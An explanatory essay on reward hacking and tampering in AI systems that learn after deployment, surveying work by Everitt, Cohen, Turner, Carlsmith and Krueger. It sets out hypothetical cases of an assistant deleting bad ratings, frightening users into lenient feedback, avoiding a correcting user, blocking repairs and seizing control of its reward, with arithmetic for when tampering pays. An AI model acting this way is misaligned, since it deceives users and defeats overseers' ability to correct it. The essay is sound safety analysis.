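# Reward hacking and manipulation of training signals in continually learning AI systems

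## Learning from feedback that does not end

In reinforcement learning, a computer system's actions receive numerical scores, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Developers have used it to train programs that play backgammon and Go, and they use it in the later stages of training chatbots and coding assistants. The learning usually stops before release, but in some products it continues while people use them, with scores based on users' ratings, corrections and clicks.

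Users are well placed to judge whether a product helps them, so their reactions are useful training data. But a system that learns from those reactions can also learn to score well by influencing how users react. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

### The loop

An AI office assistant might sort a company's email, book its meetings and draft its documents, with users able to rate each piece of work. The *state* is the assistant's current situation, including what is in the inbox, who is free on Thursday and what somebody has just asked for. The assistant picks an *action*, such as proposing a meeting time, and receives a *reward*, say +1 for a thumbs-up, −1 for a thumbs-down and 0 for no rating. The action also changes the state, for example when an email the assistant sends brings a reply. The *policy* is the rule the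 assistant uses to choose an action in each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

What makes this learning is the *update*. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, writes it as

$$\theta_t = \mathcal{A}(\theta_{t-1}, a_t, z_t, r_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $a$ for the action, $z$ for the assistant's internal picture of the situation, $r$ for the reward and $\mathcal{A}$ for the learning algorithm. Many algorithms come down to something simple: make an action more likely if better-than-usual reward followed it, and less likely if worse-than-usual reward did. Suppose the assistant sometimes offers one meeting time and sometimes three, and users prefer three. After enough updates it will nearly always offer three.

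The users' wishes enter that formula only through $r$. When a user gives a thumbs-up, the update strengthens whatever the assistant did, whether the draft was good or the user was in a hurry and didn't read it. The users are also part of the assistant's environment. Their habits, patience and standards for a good draft belong to the state of the world, and the assistant's actions can change them even though it never observes them directly.

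### Adding up the reward

A game of chess ends, and the next one starts from the same position regardless of the result. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a stretch of activity an *episode*. A conversation with a chatbot can also be an episode, of unpredictable length, if the chatbot carries nothing over into the next one.

The office, by contrast, is not reset overnight, so a client whom the assistant annoyed on Tuesday is still annoyed on Wednesday. A task with no terminal state and no reset is a *continuing task* (Murphy's term is "continual task"). A designer can divide the assistant's work into days and train on each day as if it were a separate game, but the division exists only in the training procedure, and Monday's actions still affect Tuesday.

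Rewards arrive one at a time, so the designer has to decide how to combine them into a single quantity for the policy to maximise. There are three standard choices, each an expected value because the outcomes are uncertain.

- Total reward over $H$ steps: $\;r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1}$
- Discounted reward: $\;r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1
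- Long-run average reward: $\;\lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\,(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{h-1})$

The undiscounted sum of rewards suits a task with a known length. On a task that never ends, the sum can grow without limit, and then it can't be used to rank policies. Discounting fixes this by giving later rewards less weight. Murphy interprets the discount factor $\gamma$ as a belief that the process has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at each step, which gives an expected lifetime of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this *effective horizon* is about 100 steps. Its duration depends on the length of a step, so for a controller that acts ten times a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ gives a horizon of about two seconds. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is *myopic*. The horizon is a gradual cutoff, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away still has about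 37% of its full weight.

The average-reward objective does no discounting at all. A thumbs-up in ten years counts as much as a thumbs-up now, and any one-off gain or loss disappears in the average. It is also where the discounted objective ends up as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) gives the bound

$$|(1-\gamma)V^*_\gamma(s) - J^*| \le (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sp}(v^*)$$

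Here $V^*_\gamma(s)$ is the best achievable discounted reward from state $s$, $J^*$ is the best achievable average reward, and $\mathrm{sp}(v^*)$ measures how much difference the starting state can make. The right-hand side approaches 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so a policy that is optimal for discounted reward with $\gamma$ close to 1 is nearly optimal for average reward.

The choice of objective can determine whether a task is worth doing. Suppose the assistant can use one step to reorganise a team's shared folders, which loses 5 points immediately but gains 1 extra point on every later step. Over $H$ steps the net gain is $(H-1) - 5$, so the job is worth doing only if $H$ is greater than 6. Under discounting, the later points add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds 5 when $\gamma$ is above 5/6, equivalent to an effective horizon of 6 steps. Under the average-reward objective, the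 job is always worth doing, even if the immediate loss were 5,000 points.

Tidy folders are harmless enough, but the same arithmetic applies to any action that lowers scores at first but keeps raising them later, whether or not people would approve of it.

### Systems that learn after release

"Continuing" describes a task, while "continual" describes a learner that goes on changing after deployment. A thermostat controller with frozen weights performs a continuing task but does not learn. Conversely, the code-completion product Cursor Tab updates its policy throughout the day, but its objective counts only one step of reward.

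In 2026 learning after release takes several forms. The lightest leaves the weights alone and gives the model a written memory. The system stores a note after each job and looks up relevant notes before starting another. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with four attempts at each. After every attempt the agent could write itself a short rule about what to do and when. When the only feedback was whether it had succeeded, Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded 1.6 times as often with memory as without it. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it never solved without memory. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, such corrections raised the success rate from about 25% to 40%.

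These effects are large for a method that changes no weights. One reason for caution is that the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Another is that the agent repeated the same tasks, so part of the gain may be recall of answers the experimenters had supplied. The verdicts were also perfectly accurate, unlike the ratings of busy office workers. Still, the experiment shows that feedback can change a system's later behaviour without changing its weights.

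Developers normally retrain large language models periodically instead of continually. They collect feedback from users, train a new version on it, test that version and release it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 essay from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), describes this as a cycle in which the model never learns while users are talking to it. According to the essay, continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, the most capable ones, and was probably some way off.

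Frequent weight updates shorten that cycle until training and use nearly merge. They are rarer, but some commercial products use them. The ride-hailing company Lyft has used a matching algorithm of this kind since 2021. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor releases new versions of its coding model Composer as often as every five hours. Even at this pace, the updates come in batches, and Cursor tests each new version before releasing it.

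Oxford AIGI reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to the weights. This distinction is useful because a developer can delete a harmful note from a memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network. A broader definition that includes changes to memory is more helpful for questions about manipulation. If a rating given today changes what the assistant does tomorrow, the assistant has some influence over its own future, whether the rating changes its weights or its memory.

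### The argument for never stopping

Some researchers think that there should be far more of this. In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning Should Be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) object to a practice they call "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it after its performance drops as the world changes. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played with a frozen policy, but that was fine because the rules of Go do not change.

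Behdin and colleagues build on a definition from Abel, Precup and colleagues. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a continual reinforcement learning problem as one where the best agents, meaning those that score highest on a stated measure of performance, never stop learning. If an agent can reach the ideal policy, it should find it and stop; a checkers program that has solved checkers has nothing left to learn. Most real settings are so complex that no policy the agent can represent, or can find with the available data and computing power, is best in every situation it will meet. If the agent still receives a score after release, it will do better by continuing to adjust to that score than by settling on a fixed policy. Behdin and colleagues call this combination of a complex setting and continuing scores *measurable deployment*, and conclude that it inherently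 calls for continual learning.

They list four ways in which the world changes around a deployed system. Conditions change on their own, as when the seasons change or a robot's joints wear. The people in charge change what they want. Situations arise that training never covered. And the system's own actions alter its surroundings. Lyft is their main example of the last kind, because sending a driver across town changes which drivers are available for the next passenger. Lyft's engineers reported millions of additional rides a year and more than $30 million in extra annual revenue, which they credit to the algorithm's ability to adapt during use. They also admitted that it is hard to trust an algorithm that can update itself, and they ran extensive trials, switching between old and new policies, before the full release.

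Behdin and colleagues largely accept that periodic retraining is already a form of adaptation, but they object that people decide when it happens, which limits the system to what people notice. However, a human decision to retrain also gives someone a chance to examine the new version before release, which has some value. Oxford AIGI gives the example of a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses certain security questions. Most users who push back have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from user satisfaction gradually refuses less. Nobody attacked it, but it is no longer the model that passed the safety tests on release. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* raises the same difficulty for alignment methods, many of which assume a single model that does not change.

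Behdin and colleagues respond to safety concerns by arguing that frozen policies are dangerous too, since they get worse over time or have to wait for a human to intervene. They sensibly recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy to switch to when the learner misbehaves. Freezing a system does have risks, but that doesn't show that the risks of continual learning are smaller.

The larger difficulty is that they explicitly limit their position to cases "where an evaluative signal exists and can be trusted". Their examples of reliable feedback are click-through rates, revenue and the rate at which users accept suggestions. But they also describe a recommender that alters its surroundings by suggesting certain content until its users' preferences change. They offer this as a reason to keep learning, but it also lets the recommender change the people who produce its clicks. If click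 rate is the measure of performance, the "best" agent in the technical sense may well be one that has made its users easier to please.

### Hacking and tampering

Reward hacking covers a wide range of behaviour, much of it mundane. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a coding model whose reward includes a measure of code complexity, and which may learn to split its code into absurdly small functions. The office assistant might learn to write long, confident summaries because hurried readers rate them highly without checking them. In both cases the scoring process is unchanged, but the system has found a gap between what earns a high score and what the designers wanted.

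*Reward tampering* is reward hacking that changes the process producing the reward: its code, its inputs or the feedback that goes into it. If the assistant has access to the company's files, it might delete the day's bad ratings from the log before the training program reads them. Every update computed from that log is then based on ratings that are more favorable overall than those users gave.

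*Feedback tampering* is reward tampering that works by influencing the feedback, often through the people who give it. For example, the assistant might start telling users that poor ratings may lead the company to withdraw the service. If users then stopped giving thumbs-down, even for bad work, the assistant would have changed the feedback without altering the log or the training program.

Ordinary reward hacking shades gradually into tampering. A flattering sentence that wins one undeserved thumbs-up looks like ordinary hacking, while a year of flattery that makes the user a more lenient judge of everything the assistant does is closer to tampering. Tampering differs in that its effects last. A padded summary earns its reward once, but a user who has become frightened or over-indulgent keeps giving good ratings to the assistant's later work.

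### Three questions that people run together

The question of whether a system will manipulate its feedback contains three separate questions, and evidence about one is often wrongly presented as evidence about another.

Whether manipulation would raise reward depends on the environment and the objective, and is determined before any training. The warning about withdrawal raises reward if users who hear it rate more generously and the objective counts enough of their later ratings to outweigh any initial irritation.

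An algorithm may never learn a behaviour, even one that would be highly rewarded. The assistant has to try the warning at least once, and the algorithm has to connect it with the ratings it brings. If the benefit arrives over three months but the algorithm credits each action only with the ratings from the same afternoon, it may never make that connection. So a proof that the optimal policy manipulates its users does not show that any particular product will do so.

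*Would the model be aiming for high ratings?* If the assistant learns to issue the warning, it may have picked up a phrase that happened to precede good ratings, much as it picked up the habit of offering three meeting times, without representing ratings internally at all. Or it may have come to pursue high ratings as a goal, and issue the warning because it predicts the effect. Users see the same message in both cases. But if the company blocks the message, an assistant that pursues high ratings has a reason to look for another way to get them, while one with only the habit does not.

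## Why a longer horizon makes tampering pay

Whether manipulation would raise reward is the easiest of these questions to answer, because simple arithmetic is often enough. Like tidying the shared folders, tampering loses reward at first and then brings a continuing gain.

### The break-even point

Suppose the office assistant earns an average of 0.6 points per step for honest work, because users like most of what it does. It could instead spend 50 steps getting into the program that records the ratings, earning nothing meanwhile, and then collect the maximum of 1 point on every later step. Over $H$ steps, honest work earns $0.6H$ and tampering earns $H - 50$. Tampering comes out ahead when

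$$H - 50 > 0.6H, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad H > 125$$

Tampering would earn the assistant 50 points instead of 60 in an episode of 100 steps, but 950 instead of 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps. If honest work earns $h$ per step and tampering takes $k$ steps to set up, the break-even point is $k/(1-h)$ steps, so an assistant that already pleases its users has to look further ahead before tampering earns more than honest work. In this example, if honest work earned 0.95 per step, the break-even point would be 1,000 steps.

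Under discounting, honest work yields a return of $0.6/(1-\gamma)$ and tampering yields $\gamma^{50}/(1-\gamma)$. Tampering yields more when $\gamma^{50}$ exceeds 0.6, or when $\gamma$ is above about 0.99, an effective horizon of roughly 100 steps. At $\gamma = 0.95$, tampering yields far less than honest work because $\gamma^{50}$ is only 0.08. Under average reward, tampering always yields more, however long the break-in takes.

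An end point also limits when tampering is worthwhile. In an episode of 200 steps, the assistant gains only if it starts within the first 75, because a later start leaves too little time to recover the loss. In a continuing task with a constant discount factor, the calculation gives the same result at every step, so a chance to tamper in the third year is worth as much as one on the first day.

If the attempt works one time in ten and a failure wastes only the 50 steps, the break-even point rises from 125 steps to 800. Under average reward, any nonzero chance of success is enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

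Repairing the program quickly is a better defence than lowering the success rate of break-ins. During the break-in, the assistant forgoes 30 points it would have received for honest work. It then gains an extra 0.4 points per step, so the change must last 75 steps to make up the loss. If engineers always restore the program in fewer than 75 steps, tampering yields less than honest work at every horizon, even under average reward, where the assistant could break in again after each repair. (A penalty for detected tampering would change the calculation further.) But a far-sighted agent therefore gains by preventing the repair.

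### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Real systems rarely have numbers as clear as these. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask by what routes an action can affect reward, a question that can be studied without numbers.

They answer it with a *causal influence diagram*, a network of nodes and arrows. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes are the rewards it maximises, and round nodes are everything else that matters. A solid arrow shows a possible causal effect, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows the information the agent has when it decides.

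In an ordinary task, the action $A_1$ affects the next state $S_2$, and that state determines the reward $R_2$. This is the route designers have in mind: the assistant writes a good draft, and the user rates it highly. Everitt and colleagues add a node for the *implemented reward function*, meaning the scoring rule that is actually running, which may differ from the one the designers intended. They write it as $\Theta^R_2$ at step 2. If the agent's actions can alter the rule, there are two routes to reward:

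$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$$

In their definition, an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the agent's observed reward. The agent may not know that it has such a goal.

Under this definition, influencing a node can be an instrumental goal only if the node lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward, which anyone can check by looking at the diagram. Such a path doesn't guarantee that the incentive exists, since an arrow shows only that an effect is possible. So Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. The agent has nothing to gain from tampering, for example, if the function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

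The horizon matters because the scoring rule at each step in the diagram depends on the rule at the step before, so a change now can affect every later reward. In a task with 1,000 rewards, altering the rule after the first reward can affect the other 999.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid. The agent moves one square at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. At every step the agent receives

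$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

where each $\Theta$ is either +1 or −1. The designers intend +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but at the start the values are the wrong way round. One square of the grid represents the user, and when the agent steps on it, both values change to the intended ones. Two other squares represent the values themselves, and stepping on either of them flips its sign. The scoring rule is therefore inside the world in which the agent acts. The designers assume that the agent will not walk around the user and will not touch the two value squares.

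Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. Once all three are there, the agent's options compare as follows.

| What the agent does | Reward received per step | Reward by the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then brings in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and brings in the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Avoids the user, flips the diamond value, and brings in everything | 3 | −1 |

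An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both values to +1 and collect everything. The detour takes a few moves and then increases the reward on every remaining step, so it would reduce the total only in a very short episode.

Avoiding the user who would correct it is the more realistic form of tampering, because the agent doesn't have to break into anything. An office assistant could do this by sending its drafts to the colleague who approves everything instead of the manager who would explain that it has misunderstood the job.

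Mathematically, the same grid could describe a game in which flipping the value squares is a legitimate move. Flipping them counts as tampering here because the designers regard those squares as the scoring rule and assume that the agent will leave them alone. In a commercial product, such assumptions may be unwritten.

In another version of the grid, the agent can't change the scoring rule but can change its input. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. One square lets it add a fake diamond to its own view, as if it had taped a picture to its camera. The agent earns the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal. If it shares a camera with the scoring rule, this blinds the agent too, but with separate cameras it can fake the scoring rule's input and still see where it is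 going.

Everitt and colleagues also propose objectives that remove these incentives, for example by having the agent evaluate its plans with its current scoring rule. Their warning applies to the standard objective, which adds up whatever rewards the agent receives.

### The message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that designers cannot keep the squares out of the grid when the agent is sufficiently advanced and learns its goal from reward, because the reward has to reach the agent by some physical route.

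Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, which removes the usual worry that the designers have picked a poor measure. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

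The agent's reward may equal the number on the box or the number that the camera sees. Both explanations fit every past reward, because the camera has always pointed at the box. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the reward is 1, the reward did not come from the number on the box. No experiment can rule out the camera explanation, since every reward the agent receives has passed through the camera. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and that "no observation can refute that".

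Correcting the agent doesn't solve the problem. The designers could press a button that means "ignore that reward", but the agent can suppose that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. This explanation fits all the evidence and is only slightly more complicated. Cohen suggests investigating whether designers could add enough complications of this kind to stop an agent from considering the camera at all.

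He lists six assumptions behind the full argument, which ends in catastrophe.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for information that is worth the price.
3. It doesn't begin by treating the camera explanation as vastly less likely than the box explanation.
4. Testing the explanations costs little compared with what the agent could gain.
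5. Its possible actions include some way of taking lasting control of its reward, if necessary by taking over the world.
6. It can beat weaker opponents, including the people trying to stop it, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The argument that tampering leads to catastrophe rests on the assumptions about taking control and beating opponents, which matter because of the agent's long horizon. An agent that cares about the next million years still gains something by cutting the risk of interruption from one in a million to one in ten million, so it benefits from any additional security. Cohen doubts that anything less than a takeover would be worthwhile for the agent, since people would switch it off if it visibly misbehaved. This objection is weaker for an assistant that has made its users more lenient, because they may see nothing wrong.

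Whether the agent tampers depends heavily on how plausible it initially finds the camera explanation. Cohen offers chess as a case where his argument fails. "Reward comes from winning" is far simpler than "I am running on a computer on Earth, and reward comes when a program registers a win", so a chess agent would never test the difference. But an AI office assistant already has to know about computers, files and people, so it needs to learn almost nothing new to consider that its rewards come from a ratings log.

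Testing whether tampering works takes steps that earn no reward, so whether a test is worthwhile depends on how many steps remain. With the earlier numbers, if a test takes five steps and the agent gives a 1% probability to the explanation under which tampering would work, the test is worthwhile when more than 880 steps remain. At a probability of one in a billion, the agent would need about 7.5 billion steps. Under average reward, any probability above zero justifies the test, as long as the test can do no permanent damage. Cohen agrees that an agent concerned only with its next five rewards shouldn't behave this way, and that switching from total to average reward would not help.

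### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

All of this describes an agent that chooses whatever brings the most reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning usually won't produce such an agent. His essay is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in response to reward and do no planning. These methods strengthen the computations that led to reward, but they don't require the network to represent reward or pursue it as a goal.

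Turner imagines a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. The updates strengthen the computations that produce this behaviour, which concern rubbish, such as where it is and how to grip it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to realise that the button alters its network, but its decisions still come from computations that steer towards a tidy room. It can foresee that pressing the button repeatedly would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor, so it has a reason not to press it. Similarly, people can know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and decide never to take it.

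Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about that. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects.

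He also points out that the theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy don't apply to agents in the real world, which can't try everything. For example, suppose each step of the 50-step break-in requires an unusual action that the assistant tries one time in ten. It would complete the sequence by chance once in $10^{50}$ attempts. Until then, every partial attempt earns less than honest work, so the updates make such attempts rarer.

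The strongest replies to Turner's essay came in its comments. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will outperform trying to complete the task, and training will gradually favour it. But if reward and the task differ only when the agent seizes the scoring process, an agent devoted to the task loses no reward during training. Lukas Finnveden replied that human feedback is rarely that accurate, and that a system can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the person will reward. Steve Byrnes countered that a slight advantage might not be decisive, since other features of training can favour a policy that scores a little lower.

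Wei Dai described how the change might happen. Suppose that the agent can see its own reward and considers trying to increase it. It may decide against this, but a small adjustment that reversed the decision would bring more reward, so training pushes it that way. Quintin Pope, whose discussions with Turner led to the essay, objected that training can't push towards a decision that the agent never tries. Whether the agent tries it depends on how it explores, and a system that keeps learning for years has many more chances to try something new.

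Turner's objection doesn't apply to algorithms that search explicitly for plans with high predicted reward. Such an agent doesn't have to discover the 50 steps by chance, since it can predict where they lead. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a later forum post, reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner accepts that reward is the target for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, but doesn't think training will produce anything like it.

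In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen replies that a capable agent often has to discover what counts as success. He imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it could then interfere with that observation. He thinks evolution was just slow. Sperm banks haven't existed long enough to affect how people behave, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world can train on situations that haven't happened yet.

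The video-game example works less well for an office assistant, which can learn what people want by reading their instructions. Turner's robot also shows that a system can know the source of its reward without wanting it. His objection is now weaker for language models, however. In 2025 he acknowledged that he had not understood how training on text could give a model thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and that human feedback may well strengthen those thoughts.

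Turner advised keeping the button away from the system until it can foresee what pressing it would do. Developers of a product that learns from its users can't do this, because the system can influence the people who rate it from the first day. The system may also reach tampering without first going through 50 unrewarded steps. Flattery that gradually makes a user more lenient can earn slightly better ratings right away, so ordinary updates would reinforce it even if the system doesn't plan ahead.

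These arguments don't establish what a trained model would be aiming at. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a model that wants reward and a model with a quite different long-term goal can both behave in ways that training favours. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that involves no unnecessary reasoning about means. OpenAI, which has begun testing for reward-seeking, notes that a model might pursue its grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other goal.

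A model whose goals did not include reward might still tamper. Pope suggested that Turner's robot would probably try to control the button anyway, to prevent updates that would change its goals. The break-even calculation would not apply to such a robot, since it would give up points to keep its goals.

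## How learning algorithms come to look past the end of an episode

The break-even calculations assumed that the designer chooses the horizon. If the office assistant trains on one day at a time, and no reward carries over between days, training should never favour a break-in whose reward comes next month. Some training procedures favour such actions anyway, because part of the procedure responds to consequences that the designer expected to have no effect on training.

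### What counts as an episode

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming stretch of activity that the designers have chosen to call an episode. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time after an action over which training actively penalizes a model for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from the start of January to the end of June, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because an update can't depend on events that haven't happened yet, but it may be much shorter.

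The episode that designers define often matches the period that training optimizes over, since designers tend to end episodes where the environment resets. But defining where an episode ends doesn't stop training from optimizing for what comes after. For example, even if each word that a language model predicts is called an episode, training can still push the model to think further ahead. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, later predictions draw on earlier computations, so training also adjusts those computations to help with later words.

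Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which needn't match a transcript. If developers train a model to do a job and then confess any cheating, and they reward the confession separately, the confession is a separate episode. If a manager gives an AI assistant one overall rating for a month's work, the hundreds of conversations from that month form a single episode.

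Researchers sometimes deliberately extend the span over which an agent's performance is measured. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes language-model agents that attempt the same task several times and can see the full record of earlier attempts. The environment resets after each attempt, so the agent carries only information into the next one. Performance is measured across all attempts, so a poor first attempt can be worthwhile if it teaches the agent something. In an office, which never resets, an agent trained this way could also benefit from changes it had made to its users.

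### Is the concept confused?

Training that responds only to results within a short incentivized episode can still produce a model whose goals extend past the end of that episode. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes might develop the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time.

A commenter on Carlsmith's post thinks the concept of an "incentivized episode" obscures this point. By definition, we know which events do the incentivizing but not what they incentivize, so the commenter suggests "incentivizing episode" as a better name. Suppose developers could detect concern for the distant future in a network's internal activity and rewarded it immediately. The training would then push very directly for a long-term goal, even though no reward was delayed.

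Carlsmith had seen part of this problem. A company that wants a model to raise next year's profit can't wait a year for each update, so it might reward actions that look likely to raise profit. If the company judges those actions well enough, the highest-scoring model may be one that actually pursues long-term profit. Carlsmith still classes that goal as beyond the episode, because the updates depend on a forecast of profit, not the profit itself, but he admits that a precise definition is hard.

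The commenter is right that a short incentivized episode doesn't imply a short-sighted model. The term is still useful for the narrower question of which later ratings can change the assistant's weights because of something it did today. Engineers can answer much of this question by reading the training code, and the answer determines whether training would reinforce tampering that takes a long time to raise ratings.

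### Does training reward a sacrifice?

Carlsmith imagines an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode. An agent that always gives earns about ten times as much over a year, but this doesn't mean that training must favour giving.

This is a mistake for at least some algorithms. A policy-gradient method reinforces actions that earned more reward that day. An agent that inherits 10 points ends the day with 10 if it gives and 11 if it keeps, and an agent that inherits nothing ends with 0 or 1. Keeping earns one more point in either case, so the method reinforces keeping. A participant in the forum discussion *How do you even tell that an algorithm is optimizing something?* says that most algorithms in use roughly optimise reward per episode and usually don't optimise across episode boundaries.

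Carlsmith wasn't entirely sure about this. An agent that inherits 10 points does much better than it expected, so the update strengthens whatever it did that day, which may well be the generous habit that produced the inheritance. Some algebra settles the matter for the simplest methods. Split the reward into an inherited part $f(s)$ and a part $g(a)$ that depends on today's action. The update is proportional to

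$$\big(f(s) + g(a) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

where $b$ is the usual reward and the last factor is the change in weights that makes action $a$ more likely. If the agent draws its action from its current policy without seeing what it has inherited, that last factor averages to zero, and so does its product with $f(s)$. On a lucky day the inheritance strengthens giving if the agent happened to give and keeping if it happened to keep, and over many days these pushes cancel. The inheritance makes learning noisier but doesn't favour generosity.

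But the cancellation depends on details of the algorithm, and a change that seems unrelated to the horizon can eliminate it.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests to find out which changes make a learning algorithm look past the end of an episode. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their name for a change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. When a crash predictor trained in summer is first used on a snowy road, its inputs change, but it didn't cause the change. If its warnings lead drivers to brake, it has changed its own data, and the change is welcome. The shift is a problem in cases like a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks, because it can improve its score either by predicting better or by driving away readers who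 are hard to predict.

Krueger and colleagues describe incentives with three terms.

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve measured performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

The recommender has an incentive to drive readers away whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. An algorithm that never sees how its choices affect its audience will not discover this incentive. Even an algorithm that discovers it may not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles repel which readers.

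An incentive to manipulate is present if manipulation would raise reward, revealed if the algorithm would learn to manipulate, and hidden if it is present but not revealed. None of these terms describes what a trained model is aiming at. Hiding an incentive is weaker than forbidding the behaviour, since a recommender with no incentive to change its readers' tastes may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer allowing such accidental changes to giving the system an incentive to *preserve* people's tastes, which might lead it to shield them from good arguments.

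### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In their main test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating in both rows. Having cooperated at the previous step gives 1 more than having defected, in both columns. Each act of cooperation therefore lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates receives 0 per step, and one that always defects receives −1/2. A cooperator that defects once and then resumes cooperating gains 1/2 at that step and loses 1 at the next.

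Cooperating gives a higher discounted return than defecting when the discount factor γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the agent should defect every time. The designers want it to defect in this game, because cooperating stands for investing in one's own future inputs, as the assistant does when it works today to make its users more lenient tomorrow.

Another version uses supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict correct answers. The program guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for the current step is zero for each. However, a guess above 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other at the next step. A program that makes this guess trades a larger error now for an easier problem later.

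Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. In the game, the ordinary learner, a policy-gradient agent with a single parameter, learned to defect, as expected from the cancellation argument.

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, a method for tuning learning automatically. It trains many learners in parallel. At fixed intervals, measured in training steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. The individual learners were still fully myopic, and the rewards were the same as before. Even so, large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate. Short intervals allow more rounds of selection, and a large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent to copy.

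### Two ways across the boundary

One explanation is that selection operates on a longer timescale than learning does. An agent that cooperates throughout a ten-step interval finishes it with more reward than one that defects throughout, and only the outer algorithm compares the two. To isolate this cause, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient learner that adjusted the agents to raise their total reward over the last several steps of an interval. Cooperation appeared again, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

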